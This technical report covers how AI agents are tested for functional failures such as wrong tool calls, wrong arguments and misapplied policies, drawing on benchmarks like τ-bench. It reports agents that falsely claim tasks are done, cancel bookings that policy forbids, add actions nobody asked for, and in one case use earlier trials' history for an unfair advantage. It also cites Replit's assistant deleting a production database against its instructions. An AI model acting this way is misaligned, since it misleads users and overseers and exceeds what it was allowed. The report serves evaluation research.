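# Functional failures of AI agents: wrong tool calls, misread documents and answers to the wrong question

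## What a functional failure is and why input-output pairs reveal it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model receives a request in ordinary language and can output text or a call to a named function, such as a flight search or an update to a customer's record. A surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or reaches a limit on time or steps. Companies use such agents to change bookings, work through support tickets, query databases and summarise documents.

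An agent fails functionally when it does not do the task someone gave it. For example, it might change the wrong booking, file an incorrect ticket, return the wrong rows from a database or misstate a document. These failures are easy to miss because the agent's closing reply can read as if it had completed the task. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent checks the reservation and confirms that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

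Anyone who knows what the guest asked for can catch this at once by looking at the booking after the run, without knowing how the model works. Testing with input-output pairs relies on this. The tester fixes the input, works out what the output should be, runs the agent and compares its output with the expected one. A few lines of code can make that comparison for some tasks, but for others nobody can write down the right output in advance.

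### What goes into a run and what comes out

A tool call is the model's structured request to run a function. It gives the function's name and arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a booking number. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. It describes a single tool call as a step (s, a) → (s′, o), in which the tool takes the current records s and the call a and produces new records s′ and an observation o. The agent sees only the observation, not the records. The airline part has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which can change records.

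The agent also receives rules, usually in a plain-prose policy document that says which fares allow changes, who gets a refund, and how many free bags a gold member has. The tools enforce some of these rules. In τ-bench, for example, using a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error. The agent must apply other rules itself. Baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin, so the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter that number in the booking call. These rules matter most for testing because the agent can break them without triggering an error message.

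When the run ends, a tester can examine the output and the run record. The output is the reply to the user and the final state of the databases and files the agent could change. The run record, often called a trace or trajectory, is a full log of messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking. The announcement is part of the record, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the surrounding program together, so a poor result may come from either.

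Testers then check whether the output is good enough, often with a short program. If the answer is free text, they may use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answer or run.

### A flight change and four ways to get it wrong

The definitions use an invented case. A traveller writes, "Please move my flight to Lisbon on 14 May to the next day, same cabin." Reservation K7Q2 holds one seat in premium economy on a Standard fare. The airline flies the route once a day and has free seats in every cabin on the 15th. Its rules allow one date change on a Standard fare, for 40 euros, and none on a Basic fare. The traveller has agreed to pay the fee with the card on file.

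A tester can work out the right result from this. K7Q2 should show 15 May and premium economy, the card should show one charge of 40 euros, and every other record should stay as it was. The reply should give the new date and the fee.

An agent's input x consists of the request, the starting records and the rules, and its output y consists of the final state and the reply. The agent fails functionally when y is outside A(x), the set of acceptable outputs for that input, whatever the cause. Judging an output therefore requires knowing the input. If K7Q2 were on a Basic fare, the same move to 15 May would be the failure, and leaving the records untouched would be right. In a similar case from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, but the policy forbids it, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead.

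The test is then a function that takes the output and returns pass or fail:

```
def test_next_day_same_cabin(final_records, reply):
    return (final_records == expected_records
            and "15 May" in reply
            and "40" in reply)
```

Here `expected_records` is a copy of the starting records with the date and the charge filled in. Because the function compares all the records, it also fails a run that moves the flight correctly but cancels another customer's booking. Yao and colleagues score their tasks the same way, by multiplying two scores of 0 or 1, one for the final database and one for required facts in the replies, so a run passes only if both are right.

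Four wrong results show how different the routes to a failure can be:

| Failure | What the agent does | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Cancels K7Q2, then books a new seat for 15 May | K7Q2 cancelled, a new reservation at that day's price |
| Wrong argument | Calls the change tool with the right date and the cabin "economy" | K7Q2 on 15 May, in a lower cabin |
| Misread fare rule | Applies the Basic rule to a Standard fare and refuses | No change |
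| Correct answer to a different request | Lists the flights and prices for 15 May accurately, then stops | No change |

None of these runs has to produce an error message. In the first, the traveller still reaches Lisbon on the right day but may have paid much more. In the last two, one agent misunderstood a rule and the other misunderstood the request. The test fails both, but they leave identical records, so the final state doesn't show which agent made which mistake.

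### Why comparing outputs is enough to find the failure

A functional failure is defined by its result, so evidence about the result is enough to establish it. A tester who finds that K7Q2 was downgraded to economy class has found the failure, and does not need to show that the model overlooked the words "same cabin" or that the tool's description was confusing.

The tester can also observe the result. For example, a program can read a booking directly from the database without relying on the agent's account of it. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a system for running such tests, is designed so that the agent works through the tools it has for the task, while the test collects the changed records through a separate channel that the agent never sees.

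A functional failure can therefore be found without knowing its cause. This is useful with language models, because their internal workings are hard to interpret and, for many commercial models, closed to outsiders. Software testers have long separated finding a failure from explaining it. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a standard syllabus from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, describes how a person's error leaves a defect in the product, which may cause a failure when the software runs. Testing can trigger the failure, while debugging is the separate work of looking for the defect and removing it. In an agent, the defect may be a vague sentence in the instructions, a badly described tool or something in the model itself, and comparing the output with the input reveals the resulting failure equally well in each case.

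Lastly, the tester can restore the starting records and run the case again to check whether a repair worked or how a second model handles the same request. Repeated runs are also necessary because the same agent can pass a case once and fail it the next time. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. That many runs is practical only if a program resets the records and compares the results.

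Microsoft and Anthropic both advise against routinely testing whether an agent followed a prescribed sequence of steps, such as looking up the booking, then the customer, and then making the change. Such a test would fail an agent that skipped an unnecessary lookup, or repeated one after a temporary fault, but still left the right records behind. Some tasks do require or forbid a particular step, and for those the tester must also check the calls.

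A mismatch establishes a failure if the expected result is right and the tester controlled the run, but a match establishes only that this run left the right result in this case. ISTQB states the general principle that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that they are absent. Comparing results can also miss a fault along the way when the final state is correct. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might process a customer's return without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires, and still pass.

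### The conditions

Everything above assumes that the tester controls the run. A test has to provide five things before anyone can attribute a final state to one run of the agent. Microsoft names four of them, and the fifth comes from the testing literature.

The tester has to know what the records contain before the agent starts. Without knowing whether premium economy has a free seat on 15 May, the tester can't tell whether the agent should move the booking or apologise.

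Only the tools that the test controls must be able to change the records. If a nightly job at the airline also edits reservations, or a colleague edits them by hand, a difference between the expected and final records could come from those edits rather than from the agent. This is one reason testers prefer a copy of the system to the live one.

The user's goal has to stay the same in every run, which is hard to ensure when the agent can ask questions. Many tests use a second language model to play the customer. In the quiet-room task, this model has the booking reference and the room preference and gives them only when the agent asks. If its instructions leave something open, its answers can differ from run to run. For example, Yao and colleagues note that if the payment method is unstated, the simulated customer may choose different cards in different runs, which changes the final database.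 They therefore wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read what happened and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. For the shop tasks, they then ran more than 40 trials per task and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero.

Each run also needs a clean environment, because changes left by earlier runs can hurt or help an agent. For instance, an earlier run may have already taken the last seat on the 15th. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of code changes from previous trials. ThinkingBox avoids this by starting new server processes from the same records for every attempt and shutting them down afterwards.

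The fifth condition is agreement on the expected result. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) observes that software engineering is partly a social process, so engineers may differ on what counts as correct behaviour, and then assumes agreement in order to proceed. Testers of agents cannot assume it so easily, because requests in ordinary language can be read in more than one way. If the traveller had asked to move the flight "by a day", one engineer might expect 15 May, another might expect 13 May, and a third might expect the agent to ask which date was meant. Anthropic's practical standard is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. If they do not, the task needs rewriting before its scores can tell testers much. Even agreed results can be mistaken, in which case the test consistently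 gives the wrong verdict.

### Functional and non-functional, from the outside and the inside

Software testers would recognise this as black-box functional testing. Black-box tests are based on a description of what the system should do, and imbus' glossary, *The software testing technical terms*, defines them by the "external inputs and outputs" of the thing under test. White-box tests are based on the system's internal structure. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes a form of white-box testing for agents. The method records traces, replaces the live model with scripted responses so that runs repeat exactly, and checks individual steps with assertions. The paper's case studies report faster diagnosis of root causes, but the evidence is only qualitative. Because the scripted responses supply the model's decisions, these tests exercise the code around the model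 and cannot reveal that the real model would have picked the wrong cabin.

ISTQB describes functional testing as checking "what" a system should do, and non-functional testing as checking "how well" it behaves, such as its speed, security, ease of use and reliability. If the agent moves the traveller's flight correctly but takes 20 minutes, it has met the functional requirement and probably missed a non-functional one.

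The line is less clear for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that average task success doesn't measure how consistently an agent behaves, how it copes with disturbances, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, or how much harm its failures do. One of its examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Those instructions are part of the input, so this is a functional failure by the definition given earlier. But a pass-or-fail test scores it the same as a badly formatted date, so severity has to be measured separately.

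Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects target non-functional requirements. They take the figure from *Tangent*, an empirical study by Pan and others, and add that most of these tests concern security, with much less attention to performance, memory or recovery from faults. They draw the boundary slightly differently from this report and count compliance with policies as non-functional, so they would class a booking that breaks a fare rule as a non-functional failure.

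Most of the remaining 92–93% do not check whether agents do their tasks. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of testing effort goes to the deterministic parts of agent software, such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% to the part where the language model makes decisions. Prompts, the written instructions to the model, appear in about 1% of tests. A typical functional test in these projects would thus confirm that `change_flight` stores the date it receives, but few tests check whether the agent sends the right date.

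In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found security or safety tests in 95 of 157 popular open-source agent projects, or about 60%. This is consistent with the low share of non-functional tests because they count projects, so a project with one security test among hundreds of ordinary ones counts fully. They also found conventional tests in 137 of the projects and conclude that these dominate, while tests of behaviour over several tool calls are much less systematic. They still defend conventional tests, arguing that many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, such as a program parsing a tool's argument incorrectly.

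### Where the expected result comes from

The comparison needs a standard, and supplying one is an old difficulty in software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications on it from 1978 to 2012. The paper defines a test oracle, which decides whether a run passed, as a function from a sequence of test activities to true or false. The function can be partial, so it may give no verdict on some sequences. Test activities include everything the tester does to the system, such as supplying database contents, and everything the tester observes, such as the resulting database state. Returning the system to its start, called a reliable reset, is also an activity. These definitions were written long before language-model agents, but they apply unchanged to the flight change.

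Barr and colleagues also define two ways for an oracle to be good, comparing it with an ideal oracle G that is always right. An oracle D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so it never passes a wrong answer. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it never fails a right one. The small test function above is incomplete because it fails a correct reply that writes the date as "May 15". If it checked only the date of K7Q2 and ignored the cabin, it would also be unsound, because it would pass the case where the traveller was downgraded. They note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody has access to G outside trivial cases.

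The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable verdict when the right answer is unknown or hard to find. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The right answers for that function are known, so its output is easy to check, but for most real programs someone would have to work out the answers by hand. Huo and colleagues consider the problem especially severe for agents, because the same question can have several acceptable answers, and which are acceptable may depend on who is asking.

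Testers have some partial ways to check outputs without an expected result for the whole task, and most carry over to agents. They can state a condition that every right output must meet, such as that the cabin stays the same. They can compare two related runs, since "move my flight to the next day" and "I need to fly a day later" should leave the same records. Or they can give one request to two different agents and investigate any disagreement. These methods still miss many mistakes, because comparing two runs doesn't reveal a mistake they share.

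*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) notes that companies running agents for real customers typically have a judge model read each conversation, since nobody has annotated the right outcome. Im tested such a judge on 2,160 runs with airline and shop tasks. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time on a second reading but agreed with the comparison of final records on only 56.2% of runs, so its consistency is no evidence that its verdicts are right. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended pleasantly and the judge passed it.

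Im compared the judge with a very crude check: whether the task called for any change to the records, and whether one occurred. Of the 11 runs that human annotators had confirmed contained forbidden changes, the check caught all 11, while the judge passed 10 or 11 depending on the set-up. In the Lisbon flight example, the same check would catch the misread fare rule and the answer to a different request, because in both cases the task required a change and none occurred. It would miss the wrong tool and the wrong cabin, which can be caught only with the full expected record.

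A judge model is more useful when its question is narrow. In the quiet-room task, ThinkingBox compares the records by program and asks the judge one thing only, whether the reply makes clear that the room is subject to availability. There are many ways to phrase that, and matching exact words would reject most of them. So the more of a task's output consists of fixed records, the less a test has to depend on anyone's reading of a text. Four common tasks differ widely in this respect, the third of them being queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases:

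| Task | What the tester compares | How direct the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | Final booking records with the expected records | Direct: a program can check every field |
| Support ticket | The ticket's fields with their expected values, and the agent's report with the ticket | Direct for fixed fields, less so for free text |
| SQL query | The rows returned with the rows from a correct query | Direct for the rows, although a wrong query can return the right rows by chance |
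| Document summary | Each statement with the document | Indirect: many different summaries are right, so a person or a judge model has to weigh the meaning |

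## Wrong tools and wrong arguments in flight booking

An agent that books, changes and cancels flights works almost entirely through tool calls, and the most important calls change a record. A program can check those records field by field, so booking is the easiest of the four tasks to test. Many published tests of this kind follow the design of τ-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. Sierra has extended the benchmark twice since 2024.

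### How τ-bench sets up and scores a task

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench's databases and tools by hand, used a language model to help fill the databases with customers, orders and reservations, and then wrote and checked the tasks by hand. Each task gives the simulated customer a private instruction that the agent never sees, so the agent has to ask what the customer wants. It looks things up with read tools, such as a flight search, and changes the database with write tools, such as a cancellation. A mistake with a read tool can mislead the agent, but only a write tool can damage a booking.

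In the paper's worked example, which is set in the shop, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow only one, so the agent has to find her order, look up the cheapest bed and chair, and work out that the exchange would save $41.64 while the return would give her $54.04. The agent must make only one write to the database, to return the bottle, and must include both amounts in its messages.

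Yao and colleagues calculate the score as r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is the score for the final database and r_output is the score for the required facts. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the two required figures, 54.04, scores 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that quotes both figures but then exchanges the furniture or returns nothing scores 0 × 1 = 0.

The test's author does not have to write out the whole expected database. A short list of correct calls is enough, because the program can run those calls on a fresh copy of the starting records:

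```
expected_records = replay(reference_calls, fresh_copy(starting_records))
r_action = int(final_records == expected_records)
r_output = int(all(fact in agent_messages for fact in required_facts))
reward   = r_action * r_output
```

For the Lisbon flight, `reference_calls` would hold one call that moves K7Q2 to 15 May in premium economy, and `required_facts` would hold the new date and the fee.

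OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, continuously runs the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, and describes individual runs in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). In one task, a customer wants three changes to reservation FQ8APE: three more checked bags, a new passenger named Omar Rossi, and an upgrade from basic economy to economy, all paid for with a gift card. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found the right reservation among several, confirmed the changes and the payment method, and made all three changes, so it scored 1. The test gives no partial credit, so it would have scored 0 if it had forgotten the bags.

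### The ways a call goes wrong

Two published schemes help a tester name what went wrong. *ToolScan* (Kokane and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, sorts faulty calls into seven types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists them as too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, repeated calls, invented function names and invalid formatting. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) checks the whole response to see whether the model called a tool when it needed one and used what came back.

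The table applies both schemes to the Lisbon example. The tool and argument names are invented.

| Failure | In the flight change | ToolScan type | ToolFailBench label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | Announces the new date without calling any tool | Too few calls | Tool-Skip |
| Wrong tool | Cancels K7Q2 and books a new seat | No exact match | No exact match |
| Invented tool | Calls `postpone_flight`, which does not exist | Invented function name | Tool-Skip |
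| Wrong value | Sends the cabin "economy" | Wrong argument value | None |
| Wrong name or type | Sends `day` where the tool expects `new_date`, or text where it expects a number | Wrong argument name or type | Tool-Skip if the call never runs |
| Repeated call | Sends the same change twice and charges the fee twice | Repeated call | None |
| Missing second action | Moves the flight but forgets a bag the traveller also asked for | Too few calls | None |
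| Forbidden change | Moves a reservation on a Basic fare | None | None |
| Ignored result | Reads a fee of 40 euros and quotes 30 | None | Result-Ignore |
| Embellished result | Adds a seat number that no tool returned | None | Output-Fabrication |
| Unneeded call | Searches for flights when asked what "premium economy" means | None | Unnecessary-Tool-Use |

Neither scheme has a label for the forbidden change, because the call itself can be flawless and only the fare rules make it wrong.

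A tool normally rejects a call with an unknown function name, a missing argument or text in place of a number, and returns an error. The agent can then correct itself, and many such mistakes do no harm. But a call that wrongly sets the cabin to "economy" is still valid, so the tool carries it out and the agent receives a normal confirmation.

OpenRouter describes a run with both kinds of mistake. A customer wanted to remove a passenger, Sophia, from reservation GV1N64. The policy forbade changing the number of passengers, and the right answer was to move both passengers to basic economy and refund $5,244. The small model Llama-3.1-8B began with a write call that used a reservation number the customer had never given, for a "John Doe" who did not appear in the data. After it found the real booking, it sent a list of one passenger for a reservation that held two. The tool returned a message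 that the numbers did not match, and the model made the same call four more times. It finally quoted a made-up $200 refund. All of its arguments had the right format, so a test that checked only format would have rated the model much too highly.

Repetition can also use up a whole run. In another task, GPT-4o-mini tried to pay for a round trip with gift cards, a certificate and a credit card, but the amounts did not add up to the price. The model sent the same call dozens of times, and got the same error each time, until it reached the 200-step limit. Such a run scores 0 without a database comparison. It is worse if the tool accepts the repeated call, because the traveller may pay twice.

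GPT-4o-mini also made a change that the policy forbids. A customer asked to cancel EHGLP3, a basic economy booking more than 24 hours old and without insurance. The policy does not allow such bookings to be cancelled. The model looked up the reservation, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In a different run of the same task, it correctly refused.

A test can only reveal forbidden changes if some of its customers ask for them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had two judge models read all 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, the latest version of the benchmark, and mark which policy rules each request would break. Depending on the judge, only 31% or 46% of the rules had at least three tasks that tested them. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles the remaining rules, and testers who have their own policy should count the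 tasks for each rule before relying on the average.

Agents also make changes that no rule forbids but nobody requested. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that many models carry out the expected actions correctly and then add another that seems helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as replacing a card. Comparing the full databases also catches these additions.

### Comparing the call or comparing the database

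One way to check a booking is to examine the call as the model wrote it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (Patil and colleagues) does this in its single-turn tests. A program parses the call into its function name and arguments, so spacing and the order of named arguments make no difference, and compares them with a list of accepted answers. The call doesn't have to run, so a tester needs only that list and the tool's description.

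The other is the database after the run, as in τ-bench. This requires working tools, a copy of the records and a way to reset them, but any sequence of calls that leaves the right records behind will pass. The two methods disagree even on a task as small as the Lisbon change. In this table, the reference is a single call that moves K7Q2 to 15 May in premium economy:

| What the agent does | Right result? | Comparing the write calls | Comparing the databases |
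|---|---|---|---|
| Sends exactly that call | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Sends it with the cabin "economy" | No | Fail | Fail |
| Misspells the cabin, gets an error, then sends the right call | Yes | Fail, if the test counts every attempt | Pass |
| Sends the right call, which times out without effect, and reports success | No | Pass | Fail |
| Sends the right call and also cancels another reservation | No | Pass, if the test looks only for the expected call | Fail |
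| Sends the right call and quotes a fee of 30 euros | No | Pass | Pass |

In the third row, comparing calls produces a false fail, because the traveller got what they asked for. In the fourth, it produces a false pass, because the model requested the right change but the change never happened. Comparing databases gives the right verdict in both cases. Both methods give the wrong verdict in the last row, so τ-bench multiplies the database score by a second score for the agent's messages. OpenRouter gives the example of a customer who wanted to downgrade five business-class reservations and know the total saved. GPT-4o-mini made all five changes correctly but added up an incomplete list of fares and told the customer $14,965 instead of $23,553. The run scored 0 even though the databases matched.

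Comparing databases can also miss errors. A read tool doesn't change the records, so the comparison won't show that the agent searched for flights on the wrong day unless the mistake affects a later write or the reply. An agent that adds a bag by mistake and then removes it may also pass. OpenRouter points out that when the right result is no change, an agent that refuses every request or transfers every customer to a human scores the same as one that checks the reservation and cites the right rule. To catch such an agent, a tester can pair each forbidden request with an allowed one that differs in a single fact, such as the same cancellation with and without insurance.

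τ²-bench computes a hash of each database, a short fingerprint of its full contents, and checks whether the two hashes are equal. If they aren't, the tester knows that the databases differ but not how. A tester who also saves a field-by-field comparison will see that the cabin changed from premium economy to economy.

Evaluators should therefore use the final state of the database to decide whether an agent that changes bookings passed, and use its calls to help explain a failure. Comparing calls alone is more useful when the tool only reads data, when its effect is outside the database (such as an email to the customer), or when no safe copy of the booking system exists. But good results on single calls don't reliably predict success on whole tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models choose functions well in the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tests, but do much worse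 when they have to keep track of changes over several turns or decide whether to call a tool at all.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

Soni's ToolFailBench tests that decision and what the model does with the tool's output. It has 1,000 tasks, 200 each from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool. The tool is a stand-in that returns a value Soni chose to contradict what a model would probably remember from training. If the model's answer contains that value, the value must have come from the tool. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but need none of them.

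Each task has two steps. The model first receives the question and the tools, and can call one. If it makes a valid call, the program returns the prepared value, and the model writes its final answer with no further calls allowed. A fixed program and two judge models then each choose a label, and the majority label is used. Tool-Skip means that no valid call ran. Result-Ignore means that the model called the tool but did not use the returned data. Output-Fabrication means that the model added structured details the tool never returned.

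These are the results, in per cent, for seven of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns of figures cover the tasks that need a tool and add up to 100, apart from rounding. The last column covers the tasks that need no tool.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
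| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84 | 17.45 | 4.30 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and then ignored the result. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same score in the first column, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results more than twice as often and skipped fewer calls, so repairs to the two agents would have to start in different places. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 78% of the tasks that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did, so size doesn't explain the differences.

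The order of the best models is uncertain. Grok-4.3 scored 86.33% by majority vote but 80.67% by the fixed program alone, which misses correct paraphrases. That gap is larger than the one between the first and third models. Soni also found no significant difference between the top two. The tasks are short, involve no writes and don't let a model retry a call, so the percentages don't carry over to booking agents, which can look something up later in the conversation. The labels still apply, because a booking agent that states a typical change fee from memory instead of reading the one the tool returned is making the same mistake as a model that quotes a remembered figure in ToolFailBench. A tester can check for this mistake the same way, by giving the invented airline an unusual fee.

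### Which mistakes make a run fail

In 2024, Yao and colleagues analysed 36 failed shop runs by GPT-4o. In about 55%, the agent had sent a wrong argument or given the customer wrong information. In 25% it had made a wrong decision, typically by misapplying the policy, and in 19% it had dealt with only part of the request. The sample is small and comes from one model that newer models have long overtaken, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the categories are still a useful starting point for sorting one's own failures.

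In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the calls in τ-bench runs with the expected ones and estimated statistically how deviations in writes and reads affected the odds of success. Each additional deviation in the number of writes cut the odds by 55–92% on the airline tasks and by 87–96% on the shop tasks, depending on the model. Deviations in reads had a much smaller effect. For an agent that would otherwise succeed four times out of five, cutting the odds by 55% lowers its chance of success to about 64%, and cutting them by 92% lowers it to about 24%.

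Part of this result follows from the scoring, because an extra write usually makes the databases differ and an extra read can't. But the finding also shows that agents mostly recover from missed or unnecessary lookups. It gives testers and developers a reason to examine writes first, and a confirmation step just before each write protects against more failures than one before every call.

Translating a benchmark can also show where tool calls fail. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, adapted τ²-bench to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. One version translated only the conversation, another only the tool descriptions, and a third the conversation, tools, policy and database. A program converted translated arguments back to their English values before each call, so the same final records counted as right in every language.

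Across three models, the average success rate was 62% in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, 55% when only the tools were, and 51% when everything was. The figure for tools comes from only two of the three models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. With everything translated, Thai was lowest at 45% and Mandarin highest at 58%. A company that tests its booking agent in English and serves customers in Thai could therefore badly overestimate how often it succeeds, although having only the conversation in another language lowered the average by just one point.

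Nguyen and colleagues also had a judge model count the errors in runs by GPT-5 Mini. With everything translated, the two most common errors were leaving out a required action and breaking a guideline, each occurring about 6 times per 100 agent turns. Wrong arguments (0.91 per 100 turns) and malformed calls (0.12) were a small part of the total. But translation did make the calls themselves worse. Wrong arguments were 2.8 times as frequent as in English and malformed calls 3.8 times, compared with 1.3 times for the two most common errors.

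The agent made a critical error, meaning one that departs from what the user wants or can't be undone, in 38% of runs in English and in 42% to 52% with everything translated. The agent wasn't responsible for all of the lost success, because the simulated customer also made critical errors, in 21% of runs in English and up to 31% in the translated versions. Native speakers reviewed 1,004 translated passages and found four with an error serious enough to change the right action or result. The experiments used the translations before these errors were corrected.

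These counts don't necessarily contradict the 2024 breakdown, in which wrong arguments and wrong information were the most common failures. Yao and colleagues sorted failed runs, while Nguyen and colleagues counted errors in individual turns, and one turn can contain several. The categories also overlap. An agent that misreads the baggage rule and enters two paid bags instead of one has both sent a wrong argument and broken a guideline, and different people will label that error differently. A tester comparing two agents should therefore use the same set of labels and the same labeller for both.

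### Current scores

Sierra's τ²-bench, announced in June 2025, added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent must guide them through a repair. τ³-bench, announced in March 2026, added a bank and spoken conversations. It also corrected many of the older tasks, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026). These corrections matter when reading old results because *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

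Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, shop and telephone tasks on the first attempt. In Sierra's own run, Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 81.5% on the airline tasks, 84.4% on shop and 97.8% on telephone, according to *tau-bench* on LLM Reference, a site that collects such scores. OpenRouter's airline results are slightly lower. GPT-5.1 led them with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9%, with Qwen3.5-397B at 78.3% and GPT-5.1 at 77.1%.

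So even the best agents fail about one airline task in five, but the ranking means little. In OpenRouter's October list, the first 20 entries are within 3.3 percentage points of each other, and a single model's results typically vary by two or three points between runs. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 68.0%, nine points below the older GPT-5.1. The model that simulates the customer also affects the scores. Sierra used GPT-5.2 for its Qwen run, while OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it warns sometimes ends the conversation too early or reveals its hidden instructions.

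A model's rate of tool-call errors can depend on which company hosts it. OpenRouter found that sending requests to the hosts with the best record on tool calls cut the rate from 3.9% to 1.7%. A tester who sees malformed calls should therefore try a second host before attributing them to the model.

The banking tasks are much harder. The bank's rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents, some tools appear only in those documents, and a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. When Sierra released the tasks, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of them on the first attempt. It passed only about 40% when given the relevant documents directly, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, but it passed only 20.6% of the tasks in all four of four attempts, a stricter measure known as pass^k, here with k = 4. In Artificial Analysis'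 *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same tasks, Qwen3.8 Max now ranks first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

Speech makes even a simple argument hard to get right. Sierra tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI with accents, background noise and poor telephone lines, and they completed 26–38% of the tasks. Text models completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. The voice agents often misheard one letter of a name, an email address or a confirmation code, so they could not identify the customer and failed every later step. In these runs, the agent called the right function in the correct format, but with a wrong character in one argument.

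## Ticket records that contradict the agent's report

A booking consists almost entirely of fixed fields, such as a date, a cabin and a price. A support ticket has fixed fields too, usually a status, a priority, an owner and a resolution code, but also free text in which the agent describes the request and what it did. A ticket is therefore both a result to check and a report about other results. It can look complete even if the agent falsely marked it as solved and falsely wrote that it changed a booking.

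### Reports of work that didn't happen

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026), the research paper on Microsoft's ThinkingBox, includes a failed run from the IT desk of a fictional bank. An employee, Daniel Wright, had read-only access to an admin panel and asked for write access after a promotion. The agent looked up his job, confirmed that he qualified and called the tool that grants access. The tool returned an error because he already had access to that application. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new one, checked it and recorded the work in a ticket. Instead it replied, "I've updated your access accordingly." The records contained 12 access entries instead of the expected 13, and five tickets instead of six.

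*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' mistakes, counts false reports of success after outright errors as well as after a tool returns an unknown outcome or only partial completion, such as an upload in which two of five files failed. The agent's work can also contain the false report. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent had to email a new employee the staff handbook. Its email said the handbook was attached, but the agent had attached nothing.

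In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false reports in 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench by eight models. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by saying it had completed an action. In another 44%, it admitted that it couldn't finish, handed over to a human or was still asking a question. The rest were unclear. A program classified the closing messages by their wording, and its labels matched human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

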